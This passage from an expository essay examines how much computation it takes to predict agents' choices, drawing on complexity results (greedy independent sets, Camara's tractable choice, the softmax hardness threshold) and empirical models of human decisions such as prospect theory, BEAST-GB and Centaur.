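The argument is harder to defend when the answer is copied. Someone who has seen the optimizer pack the same sack before can repeat its answer without optimizing. A defender can reply that the optimizer did the work earlier and that this work should count toward the total. In *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions*, Antoniadis, Eliáš and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about hints that a computer learns from past solutions. The time that such hints save on new problems is spent learning them.

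Their method shows how much a partly correct prediction can help. In the guard problem, it runs a standard fast procedure that, on its own, uses at most twice as many guards as necessary, but it treats the guards in the predicted posting as adding nothing to the total while the procedure runs. If the best posting has 100 guards, and the prediction includes five wrong guards and misses five right ones, the method needs at most 110. The prediction can come from a majority vote among the best postings for similar buildings. Antoniadis and colleagues also show that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast procedure can make better use of such predictions in general.

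The argument still holds if we count past work, but it no longer limits what the predictor has to do today. Once somebody has found the answer, reusing it takes almost no work. This doesn't help with new instances, though. With 60 items whose weights and values are whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 10^240 possible lists, far too many to store. Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar objection to the idea that evolution has already worked out people's best choices, on the grounds that people can handle an unlimited variety of situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met.

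## Are limited and noisy agents easier to predict?

Many agents don't find the best option every time. They may use a quick rule, as the greedy agent does, or choose partly at random. A predictor that knows the rule can run it with no more computation than the agent uses to choose. To predict the agent with less computation, it needs to use some pattern in the problem.

### Quick rules without shortcuts

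Suppose an agent is choosing guests for a dinner, and some pairs of people have quarrelled and won't attend together. The agent goes down a list of names and invites each person unless they have quarrelled with someone it has already invited. If we treat people as nodes and quarrels as links, the guests form an independent set, a set of nodes with no links between them.

The agent invites a person exactly when it has invited none of the earlier people they have quarrelled with. If each person has quarrelled only with their neighbours on the list, the agent invites every other person, starting with the first, so a predictor knows immediately that the 999th person will be invited. Other patterns of quarrels have no such shortcut. Each decision works like a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NOR gates, so someone who chose the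 quarrels could make the agent's decision about the last person match the output of any circuit.

Finding the agent's guests is P-complete, as *Greedy Sequential Maximal Independent Set and Matching are Parallel on Average* (2012) notes. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up with parallel processors. If parallel processors could solve one of them in time that grew only as a power of log n, they could do the same for every problem in P, which most researchers doubt. A predictor with many computers may therefore not get the answer much sooner than the agent does, though it could still achieve a modest speed-up or use a single faster machine. Predicting roughly how many guests the agent will invite is also P-complete.

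The hard cases depend on the order of the names. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Greedy MIS* (2017) describes a way to run the same rule in rounds. In each round, the predictor simultaneously invites everyone who comes before all the remaining people they have quarrelled with, then crosses out anyone who has quarrelled with those guests. This always gives the same guests as going down the list one name at a time. If the order is random, a few rounds are usually enough even for a long list, so a predictor with many processors can finish well before an agent that takes the names in turn.

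### Fast and consistent agents

Limited agents don't always need heuristics. According to *Decisions over Sequences* (2022), Yuval Salant showed in 2003 that a finite automaton can efficiently choose the best option from a menu, while other choice rules require much more of it. To find the best option, the automaton only has to remember the best one so far. To find the second-best, it has to remember two.

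This changes when an agent has many related decisions to make. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, considers an agent that makes n separate decisions with uncertain results, such as which of several investments to make in each of n markets. The agent is rational if it always maximizes the expected value of some utility function, and tractable if it always chooses in polynomial time. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are symmetric, so that income from one market is as good as income from another. Camara proves that, if P and NP differ, the agent's utility function must then have the form

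u(x) = f(x1) + … + f(xn)

Such an agent can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

For example, suppose an agent places two bets on the same coin toss. For each bet it can pick heads, which pays $1.10, or tails, which pays $1. If the agent cares about its total winnings w and values them at √w, it should pick heads once and tails once, for an expected utility of about 1.02. Picking heads twice gives only about 0.74, because the agent wins nothing half the time. But a narrow bracketer considers each bet alone, so it picks heads twice because heads pays more. Hedging two bets is easy, but finding the best combination of hundreds of investments that depend on the same events is NP-hard.

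Narrow bracketing greatly reduces the computation needed for prediction. If an agent has 60 decisions with two options each, a predictor that knows f can make 60 separate comparisons instead of considering 2^60 combinations. Without symmetry, Camara needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and the agent may use what he calls dynamic choice bracketing. In his example, a consumer's needs for sunscreen and for a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can plan these purchases separately for each possible location and then choose the location, and a predictor can follow the same steps.

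Camara's theorem doesn't limit what an agent does with any one menu, since a fast agent could have memorized the answer. The separate comparisons also work only when no decision changes the options for the others. In the knapsack problem, a pack's value is the sum of its items' values, but a predictor still can't consider the items one at a time, because packing one leaves less room for the others.

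An agent can also avoid bracketing by giving up rationality in Camara's sense. He shows that, for many goals, no fast agent that maximizes some expected utility can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, while fast agents that don't maximize any expected utility can guarantee at least half. This result also requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. So a predictor that knows only that an agent is fast and does well can't assume that the agent brackets its choices.

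In a later article, *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers the objection that the theorem depends on the worst case. Suppose a procedure finds the best choice within a minute on 99 percent of menus but takes a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hadn't finished, choose something else. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but the agent is then not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. The agent is easy to predict, though, because anyone who knows the procedure and the fallback can run the procedure for a minute too and arrive at the same choice.

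Many people seem to bracket their choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) ran experiments on investing, dividing money between people, and shopping. The choices of 40 to 43 percent of subjects fitted narrow bracketing, and those of 0 to 15 percent fitted broad bracketing, in which a person treats all the decisions as one problem. After adjusting for how much behaviour each model allows, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of subjects. These results don't confirm Camara's explanation, since people may bracket even when a problem is small enough to solve in full.

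### Purchases that fit an easy utility function

A record of past choices may not reveal computational limits. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) studied records of what a consumer bought at various prices and budgets. They proved that if some utility function fits such a record, then a utility function that can be maximized quickly also fits it. A finite list of purchases can therefore never show that a consumer must have solved an intractable problem.

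The result lets an economist fit an easily maximized utility function to any consistent consumer's past purchases, but maximizing that function at next week's prices won't necessarily predict what she buys then. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that if a consumer's real utility function is intractable to maximize, an easy one can't reliably predict her purchases, because it would then provide a fast way to maximize the intractable one. They also cite a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if a consumer could have any utility function that increases with the amount of each good, no finite record of her purchases guarantees useful predictions, even with unlimited computing power.

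Prediction becomes possible if the predictor can rule out most utility functions in advance. Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume that the consumer can buy fractions of goods and that each unit of a good is always worth the same to her. She then buys the goods in order of value per dollar until her money runs out, like an agent packing fractions of items. If she buys a larger share of good i than of good j, then

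v_i / v_j ≥ p_i / p_j

where v is the value of a good and p is its price. For example, if i costs twice as much as j and she still buys i first, then i is worth at least twice as much to her. Each purchase tightens the limits on these ratios, and the predictor never needs to know the values themselves. To get new purchases right with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs a number of observations proportional to

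n² ln(n²/δ) / δ

With ten goods and δ at 5 percent, this is about 15,000, ignoring the constant factor. The prices and budgets for the new purchases must also come from the same distribution as those in the record.

### Working out which heuristics an agent has

A predictor with no record of an agent's choices might know only that the agent's heuristics suit its environment. It could then try to work out which heuristics would do well in that environment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) show in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this problem can be intractable even if every heuristic is quick to run. They describe an environment by listing its situations, how each one looks to the agent, and a score for each action in each situation. The task is to find a set of heuristics whose average score reaches a given target.

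Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good enough design for a mind is NP-hard under several theories of how the mind works. In one, people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information. In another, the mind consists of specialized modules. In a third, the mind is resource-rational, meaning that it trades off the quality of its decisions against the amount of computation they require.

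Designing a classically rational agent is easy by comparison, because a short program can search through every action and choose the best, though it can take far too long to run. The heuristics run quickly, but finding them can take far too long. Rich and colleagues conclude that theories of simple heuristics move the hard problem from the mind to evolution. They argue that the problem remains hard for evolution, because random variation and selection can't do more than fast computation can.

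These are worst-case results, and Rich and colleagues suggest that the real world may be "friendly", in that it tends to present problems that minds and evolution can solve. A predictor also doesn't need to design the agent's heuristics if it can observe them, so the results limit only a predictor that has to deduce them from a description of the agent's environment.

### How noise limits accuracy

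An agent may also choose partly at random. A common model is the softmax agent, which chooses option x with probability

P(x) = exp(β v(x)) / Σ exp(β v(y)), with y ranging over all the allowed options

Here v(x) is the value of the option, and β is a precision parameter. When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β rises, the agent behaves more and more like an optimizer. Economists and psychologists often use this formula to model people's choices. For the four-item sack, it gives these probabilities:

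| Pack | Value | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and C | 47 | 73.0% | 30.5% |
| A and D | 46 | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| B and D | 40 | 0.07% | 15.1% |
| C and D | 39 | 0.02% | 13.7% |
| A | 30 | Below 0.01% | 5.6% |
| B | 24 | Below 0.01% | 3.1% |
| C | 23 | Below 0.01% | 2.8% |
| D | 16 | Below 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Nothing | 0 | Below 0.01% | 0.3% |

The best guess is always B and C, which is right about 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 31 percent at β = 0.1. These percentages are the noise ceilings, the highest accuracy any predictor can reach without foreseeing the random part of the choice.

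Noise doesn't make it easier to find the best guess. For any β above 0, the most likely option is the one with the highest value, so a predictor that always named it would solve the optimizer's problem. But the noisier the agent, the less accuracy a predictor loses with a slightly worse guess, because an option worth δ less than the best one is exp(−βδ) times as likely to be chosen. At β = 0.1, a predictor that uses the greedy rule and guesses A and D is right 27.6 percent of the time, close to the ceiling of 30.5 percent. At β = 1, it is right only 26.9 percent of the time, far below the ceiling of 73 percent.

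If the agent packs the same sack many times, a predictor that knows the probabilities can still predict how often it will make each choice. At β = 0.1, for example, it can predict that the agent will choose B and C about 305 times in 1,000. The probabilities also help predict whether the agent will pack a particular item. The optimizer leaves D behind, but this noisy agent packs D about 58 percent of the time, because D is in three of the four most likely packs. It packs A, B and C each less than half the time, so the best item-by-item guess is D alone, which the agent packs only 1.4 percent of the time.

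To compute these probabilities, a predictor needs the sum of one term for every possible pack. It can compare two packs without the sum, because the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β times the difference in value). When the weights are small whole numbers, a version of the dynamic programming table gives the sum quickly. Each entry adds the total for packs with the new item to the total for packs without it, instead of keeping the larger value. For other problems, the sum may be hard even to approximate.

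### A threshold for noise

The dinner invitations show exactly how much noise is enough to make the probabilities easy to approximate. Suppose the agent now wants as many guests as possible, still without inviting any two who have quarrelled. If each guest is worth 1, a softmax agent chooses each allowed set of guests with probability proportional to λ^k, where k is the number of guests and λ = exp(β). If Ann and Cat have each quarrelled with Bob but not with each other, the allowed sets are the empty one, each person alone, and Ann with Cat. The weights λ^k sum to 1 + 3λ + λ², so at λ = 2 the agent invites Ann and Cat with probability 4/11.

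For large networks, the difficulty depends on λ and on d, the largest number of quarrels that any person has. The threshold is

λ_c(d) = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d

For d = 3, this gives λ = 4, or β of about 1.39. In 2006, Dror Weitz published a method that approximates the sum in polynomial time when λ is below the threshold. Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, proved that no fast procedure can approximate the sum for every network when λ is slightly above the threshold, unless fast randomized procedures can solve every problem in NP. Sly and Sun (2012), in *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, extended the result to all higher values of λ, which left open only the case where λ equals the threshold. *Inapproximability of the independent set polynomial below the Shearer threshold* (2016) notes that above the threshold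 it is NP-hard even to get within an exponential factor of the sum.

The threshold marks the point where distant parts of a network can start to affect each other. Suppose the quarrels form a tree in which each person has quarrelled with one person above them and two below. Let q be the chance that the agent invites someone on a given level if it doesn't invite the person above them. On the lowest level, q is λ/(1 + λ), and on each higher level it is

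λ(1 − q)² / (1 + λ(1 − q)²)

where q on the right is the chance for the level below. At λ = 2, going up the tree gives 0.67, 0.18, 0.57, 0.27, 0.52, 0.32 and so on, and the chances settle at about 0.41. A predictor can therefore ignore the bottom of a tall tree when working out the chances near the top. At λ = 10, the chances are 0.91, 0.08, 0.90, 0.10, 0.89, 0.11 and so on, and they never settle. However tall the tree is, adding one level at the bottom changes the chances at the top from about 0.11 to about 0.89, or back again.

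A tree is easy to work through from the bottom up even at λ = 10, but other networks are not. Weitz's method converts a question about one person in any network into a question about a tree. Below the threshold, the predictor can cut the tree off at a modest depth with little error. Above the threshold, Sly's proof uses long-range effects to build switches, which are two-sided networks where the agent almost always takes most of its guests from one side or the other. He then connects many switches so that the most likely outcomes put as many connected pairs of switches as possible in opposite positions. A typical choice therefore reveals a solution to the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

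The threshold falls as people have more quarrels. It is about 1.69 for d = 4, 1.05 for d = 5 and 0.76 for d = 6. An agent with β = 0 has λ = 1, which is above the threshold for d = 6. This agent has no preference for inviting more people and picks at random from all the allowed sets, but Sly proved that even approximately counting those sets is hard. Adding noise therefore can't make every agent's probabilities easy to compute.

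As with the hardest knapsacks, the agent faces the same difficulty as the predictor. Sly notes that, for this problem, approximating the sum is as hard as drawing a random set with approximately the right probabilities, which is what a softmax agent has to do. Under the same assumption, no fast agent can behave like a softmax agent on every network above the threshold. If a fast agent behaves this way on some network, a predictor with its program can run it many times and count how often it makes each choice. With enough runs, the predictor can estimate the probability of any common choice as closely as it likes, though it still can't tell which random choice the agent will make next.

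### Learning a stable rule from examples

Noise can also make an agent's behaviour less sensitive to small changes. If A were worth 32 instead of 30, the optimizer would switch from B and C to A and D, changing its decision about every item. For a softmax agent with β = 0.1, the probability of choosing B and C would fall only from 30.5 to 28.4 percent, and the probability of choosing A and D would rise from 27.6 to 31.4 percent. This stability helps a predictor that doesn't know the agent's rule, because the agent's behaviour in one situation is then a good guide to its behaviour in similar ones.

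In 2002 Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio proved a version of this idea for yes-or-no choices that depend on yes-or-no features. They measure stability by taking a random situation, flipping each feature with a small probability, and finding the chance that the agent's answer changes. With a flip probability of 0.1, an agent that follows the majority of 61 features changes its answer about a fifth of the time. An agent that says yes exactly when an odd number of the 61 features are present changes its answer about half the time, so its old answer doesn't help predict the new one. The agents that use secret keys or decryption are similarly unstable.

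To see why stability makes learning easier, write yes as 1 and no as −1. Any rule is then a weighted sum of products of features. For example, the majority of three features is

½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½ x1 x2 x3

Flipping features at random affects long products most, because a product changes sign whenever an odd number of its features flip. The answers of a stable rule must therefore depend mostly on short products. With 61 features, only 37,882 of the roughly 2 × 10^18 products have three or fewer features (counting the constant term). A learner can estimate the weight of each short product by multiplying it by the agent's answer in each example and averaging the results. It then predicts yes if the weighted sum of the short products is positive. The method can also work for a noisy agent, because random mistakes tend to average out.

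Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio apply this to rules that give each feature a weight and output yes if the total is high enough, and to combinations of a few such rules. For a single weighted rule, the time needed to predict with an error rate of at most ε is about n raised to a power proportional to 1/ε². This is polynomial in n for any fixed error rate, but at 10 percent the power is a constant times 100, so the guaranteed time is far too long to be useful. Faster methods exist for a single weighted rule, so the theorem matters more for combinations. The theorem also assumes that each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, both in the examples and in the new situations. Real records of choices rarely meet this condition, and a rule that is stable on such random situations may be unstable on the ones an agent faces.

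## How cheaply can human choices be predicted?

Psychologists and economists mostly test their predictors on problems where the best option is easy to find, such as a choice between two gambles. Predicting an agent that maximized its average winnings would only require calculating two averages. People often take the gamble with the lower average, so they are harder to predict than such an agent. Researchers have tried to predict people's choices using rules that need a few comparisons, formulas with a few adjustable parameters, and language models with billions of parameters.

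### Choosing for a single reason

In 1996, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a heuristic called take-the-best. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two products that four experts have rated.

| Expert | How often the expert is right | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | Good | Bad |
| 2 | 80% | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 70% | Bad | Good |
| 4 | 60% | Good | Good |

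A shopper who uses take-the-best starts with the most reliable expert. If that expert rates one product good and the other bad, the shopper chooses the good one and ignores the other experts. If the ratings are the same, the shopper moves on to the next expert. Here expert 1 rates A good and B bad, so the shopper chooses A. A shopper who counted good ratings would choose B, which has three to A's two.

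A predictor that knows which rule the shopper uses can apply it in seconds, but people don't all use the same rule. In experiments that Arndt Bröder published in 2000, many more people made choices that fit take-the-best when they had to pay for each piece of information.

In an experiment with four experts like these, a mixture of two rules predicted people's choices best. The developers of Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, reanalysed the data. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. The description it generated was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than take-the-best, simple counting, or weighting each rating by the expert's reliability, but its misfit score was 181.7 (lower is better), against 72.5 for Centaur. The developers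 then looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted well. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, counting and following the most reliable expert, lowered the score to 71.7.

A formula simple enough to work out by hand predicted these choices as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the formula took much more work than using it, since the developers needed the large model to identify what their first attempt had missed.

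### How much is there to predict?

People facing the same choice choose differently, so a raw error rate doesn't show how much better a predictor could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by comparing a model's error with both a naive guess and the noise ceiling:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

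Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each student saw the same 50 lotteries and named the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each one. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts each answer as the average of other recorded answers for the same lottery. Error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual answers.

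| Predictor | Error | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value (the naive guess) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or about 95 percent. No predictor that knows only the lottery can do much better than an error of 67.38, even though that is far from zero. To do much better, a predictor would need to know something about the person.

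Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With the values that fitted the students best, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5 percent chance counts as about 10 percent and a 50 percent chance as about 33 percent. A second formula adjusts the amounts of money, but it changes little here. The theory predicts that people would accept a sure payment of about 37 instead of a 50 percent chance of winning 100, which pays 50 on average. Calculating this prediction takes only slightly more arithmetic than calculating the average. The theory's four adjustable numbers have to be estimated from data, but they then work for every lottery of this kind.

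High completeness on one dataset can be misleading. These lotteries all had just two outcomes, and Fudenberg and colleagues say they can't tell whether prospect theory describes people well or is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) therefore adds a measure of restrictiveness, which is higher for models that rule out more of the patterns people could conceivably have shown. Completeness is also calculated from the best-fitting version of a model, which a predictor can't identify without data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a variant that accounts for all of a model's possible settings, so models with many poor settings score lower.

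Simple rules can also do well in games. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people play a game the first time they see it, when each of two players has three possible moves. In one game, the player's payoffs depend on the opponent's move as follows:

| Player's move | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
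| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 63.3 |

A predictor that needs very little computation averages each row and names the move with the highest average, here move 3. This amounts to assuming that the player expects the opponent to move at random. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a more elaborate model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, but its best guess was the row with the highest average in every game in their data. In 359 games where no move was plainly inferior to another, this rule was wrong 49 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random guessing and 41 percent for the lookup table, so it was 68 percent complete. In 175 games where one row's average was far above the others, the rule was wrong 28 percent of the time and was 97 percent complete.

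The weakest result was for predicting people who were trying to be random. Online participants wrote strings of eight imaginary coin tosses, and the predictor had to give a probability for the eighth toss from the first seven. The best existing model was only 24 percent complete. Since there are only 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, a lookup table captured regularities that the models missed.

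### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

A lookup table is no help with a choice that nobody has recorded, so researchers also need predictors that work on new problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They then trained neural networks whose structure matched different kinds of theory, and measured how often each one named the gamble that most people preferred in problems it hadn't seen:

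- A network that could learn any way of valuing money, but had to treat probabilities at face value, was right 81.4 percent of the time.
- One that could also distort probabilities, as prospect theory does, was right 82.3 percent of the time.
- One with no constraints, which could let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered, was right 84.8 percent of the time.

Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that uses both gambles to select between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities. It was right 84.2 percent of the time and needed less data than the unconstrained network. The extra complexity raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the simplest network. The data may also reflect the use of online participants, who chose surprisingly close to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was clearly better, perhaps because they were choosing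 more carelessly than people in a laboratory.

These networks needed thousands of problems to train on. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, got better results by giving a machine-learning program the predictions of a psychological theory called BEAST. The theory assumes that people compare the gambles' average payoffs but also imagine a few possible outcomes of each. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes this as partly biased mental sampling. Suppose one gamble pays $3 for certain and the other has a 10 percent chance of paying $40. The risky gamble has the higher average payoff, $4, but someone who imagines one outcome of each will find the certain $3 better nine times out of ten.

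The combined model, BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive a description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and features based on BEAST's ideas, such as how often one gamble would beat the other. BEAST-GB won a 2018 competition in which 20 submitted models, trained on 210 problems, predicted people's choices in 60 new ones. The organizers collected the data for the new problems only after announcing the competition, so nobody could have tuned a model to that data.

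In a 2024 preprint of the article, Plonsky and colleagues report the completeness of several predictors on the competition problems, Peterson and colleagues' choices13k data, and HAB22, a collection of 15 other experiments.

| Predictor | Work for a new pair of gambles | Competition | choices13k | HAB22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEAST, with its original settings | Averages and simulated draws | 88.9% | 65.8% | 36% |
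| Best version of prospect theory | A weighted sum for each gamble | – | – | 93.8% |
| Unconstrained neural network | One pass through the network | – | About 88% | – |
| BEAST-GB | BEAST, other features and many small trees | 92.6% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The theory mainly reduced the amount of data needed. Trained on 176 problems, BEAST-GB predicted choices13k slightly better than the unconstrained network did after training on about 9,000. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on the full data without BEAST's own prediction, its accuracy hardly changed, so the trees could learn much of the theory from the data. But also removing the features based on BEAST's ideas raised the error by about 9 percent, which suggests that even 9,000 problems weren't enough to learn all of it.

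On HAB22, BEAST's own predictions were poor because it overestimated how much participants cared about average payoffs. The predictions still helped the trees, because BEAST ranked the problems in nearly the right order and a program can learn to correct a consistent bias. Even so, prospect theory was only one percentage point behind and took far less computation.

BEAST-GB also predicted the choices of people it had no data from. When it was trained on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested on the remaining one, it was on average 85.3 percent complete. For problems that appeared in several experiments, its error was 10 percent lower than the error from assuming that people would choose as they had in the other experiments.

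These completeness figures all measure how well models predict the share of people, or of repeated choices, that goes to each gamble. As with the softmax agent, these shares are easier to predict than any single choice. When Peterson and colleagues adapted their simpler model to individual participants, its squared error was 0.058, several times larger than for groups but still below prospect theory's 0.063. Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find it surprising that models explain more than 90 percent of the variation in choices that are partly random, and doubt that such precise predictions can show which model is right.

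### One model for 160 experiments

Prospect theory and BEAST-GB only handle gambles. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to predict choices in any psychological experiment that someone can describe in words. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), Centaur's developers started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. The training raised the probability the model assigned to each choice a participant had made, given the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the session.

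Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialized models psychologists had built for each experiment. It also beat them when its developers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or used tasks from new areas. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, notes that the developers at first called Centaur a unified model of human cognition and toned down that claim when they published the model.

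Researchers score such models by the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A model that always gave the actual choice 100 percent would score 0, and one that always gave each of two options 50 percent would score 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports a score of 0.51 for Centaur on one well-known learning task, which is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 60 percent. Much of Centaur's error may be due to randomness in what people do.

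Some critics argue that Centaur relies on shortcuts. People often repeat themselves, so a model could predict their choices well by continuing earlier patterns, without using information about the task. Oh and Gobet cite two 2025 studies in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy after researchers removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

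Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight smaller models they had trained on the same data. They removed information from the text of 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance was left. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent. When Oh and Gobet also used vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" in place of details about what participants saw and were told, the models did worse than chance. They did worse still with only the past choices. So these models use the content of the task, but a score below chance suggests that the altered text also confused them. A model trained only on past choices might do better, so the test doesn't show how much a predictor could learn from those choices alone.

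In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. As they should, the models' predictions barely changed in a task where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, but did change in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer.

Centaur is less reliable as a substitute for a participant than as a predictor of one. When it predicts a person, it is given that person's real choices up to the current trial, so a wrong guess doesn't affect the next one. When it plays the whole session, its own choices become the history, and mistakes can build up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task where the better option suddenly becomes the worse one, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. On a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data, it stuck to outdated rules more than people do, and a specialized model predicted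 people's choices better than Centaur did. Results on other tasks are more favourable. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Centaur's developers let it play the learning task by itself and found that it reproduced the mix of planners and habit-followers seen among people.

A separate objection is that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good fit alone doesn't identify the process behind a choice. Prediction doesn't require an explanation as long as new situations resemble old ones. The objection matters more when they don't, because a model that has learned the right process is more likely to predict choices correctly in an unfamiliar task.

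### The same accuracy from a smaller model

Oh and Gobet's main result is that a much smaller model can predict people in familiar experiments as well as Centaur does. They trained 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Like Centaur's developers, they left each model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many. Each model took 3 to 49 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

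A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. A typical Psych-101 session is about 4,200 tokens long, so predicting a whole session takes the small model about 5 trillion operations and Centaur nearly 600 trillion. Even the small model does far more arithmetic than the participant would need to compare the average payoffs of two gambles.

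Training on human choices improved the models' scores by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved them by only 0.019. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the one before. Oh and Gobet think the models are close to the noise ceiling for these experiments, though they acknowledge that the training method might be limiting them instead.

Model size mattered much more in 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. The eight main models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones, where the largest models did best. Only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained on human choices. A small model can therefore replace Centaur for predicting new people in old experiments, but a large one still helps with new kinds of experiment.

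### People packing knapsacks

In most of these experiments, finding the best option took little computation. In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people a harder task, solving knapsack problems on a computer. Only a minority of attempts found the best set of items. People who found it often did so quickly but didn't seem to realize it, and kept searching. This fits the proofs that an optimal choice can be hard to confirm.

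Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by the smallest number of correct items that must be packed first for the greedy rule to reach the best pack. For the four-item sack, the greedy rule alone packs A and D, worth 46. If someone puts B in first, A no longer fits, so the rule adds C and reaches the best pack. This sack therefore has a difficulty of 1. Others have a difficulty of 2 or more. People found the best pack less often as difficulty rose, although on the harder sacks the value of their packs came closer to the best possible.

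This measure requires knowing the best pack, so a predictor that can't solve the problem can't use it. In 2021, Juan Pablo Franco, working with Murawski, Bossaerts and others, found a measure that doesn't require this. Participants had to say whether any pack could reach a given value. With the four-item sack, a target of 20 is easy because A alone exceeds it, and a target of 60 is easy because the best pack would be worth only 49.2 even if items could be split. A target of 48 is harder because it lies between the value the greedy rule reaches and that upper limit.

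Large sets of random problems show the same pattern. The answer is almost always yes when the target is low compared with the capacity, and almost always no when it is high. The problems that take computers longest fall mostly in the narrow range where the answer switches. People also spent more time on problems in this range and got more of them wrong. In 2022 Franco and colleagues found similar results for satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem.

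A predictor can use a few totals to tell whether a problem is in this range, without solving it, and then predict how often people will make a mistake. To predict which wrong pack someone will choose, it would also need to know how that person searches, and the participants differed a lot.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that no practical method can learn to behave like a person from data. They imagine an engineer who can draw unlimited examples of situations and what people do in them. She wants a program, within a fixed length limit, that responds as a person might slightly more often than chance would. They proved that no polynomial-time learning method can always find such a program when one exists, unless fast randomized procedures can solve every problem in NP.

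The proof starts from a problem known to be hard. The task is to tell, from examples of questions and their yes-or-no answers, whether some short program gets all the answers right or no short program does better than chance. Anyone with the engineer's learning method could solve this by running it on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. Some short program gets all the answers right exactly when the resulting program does better than chance on the new examples.

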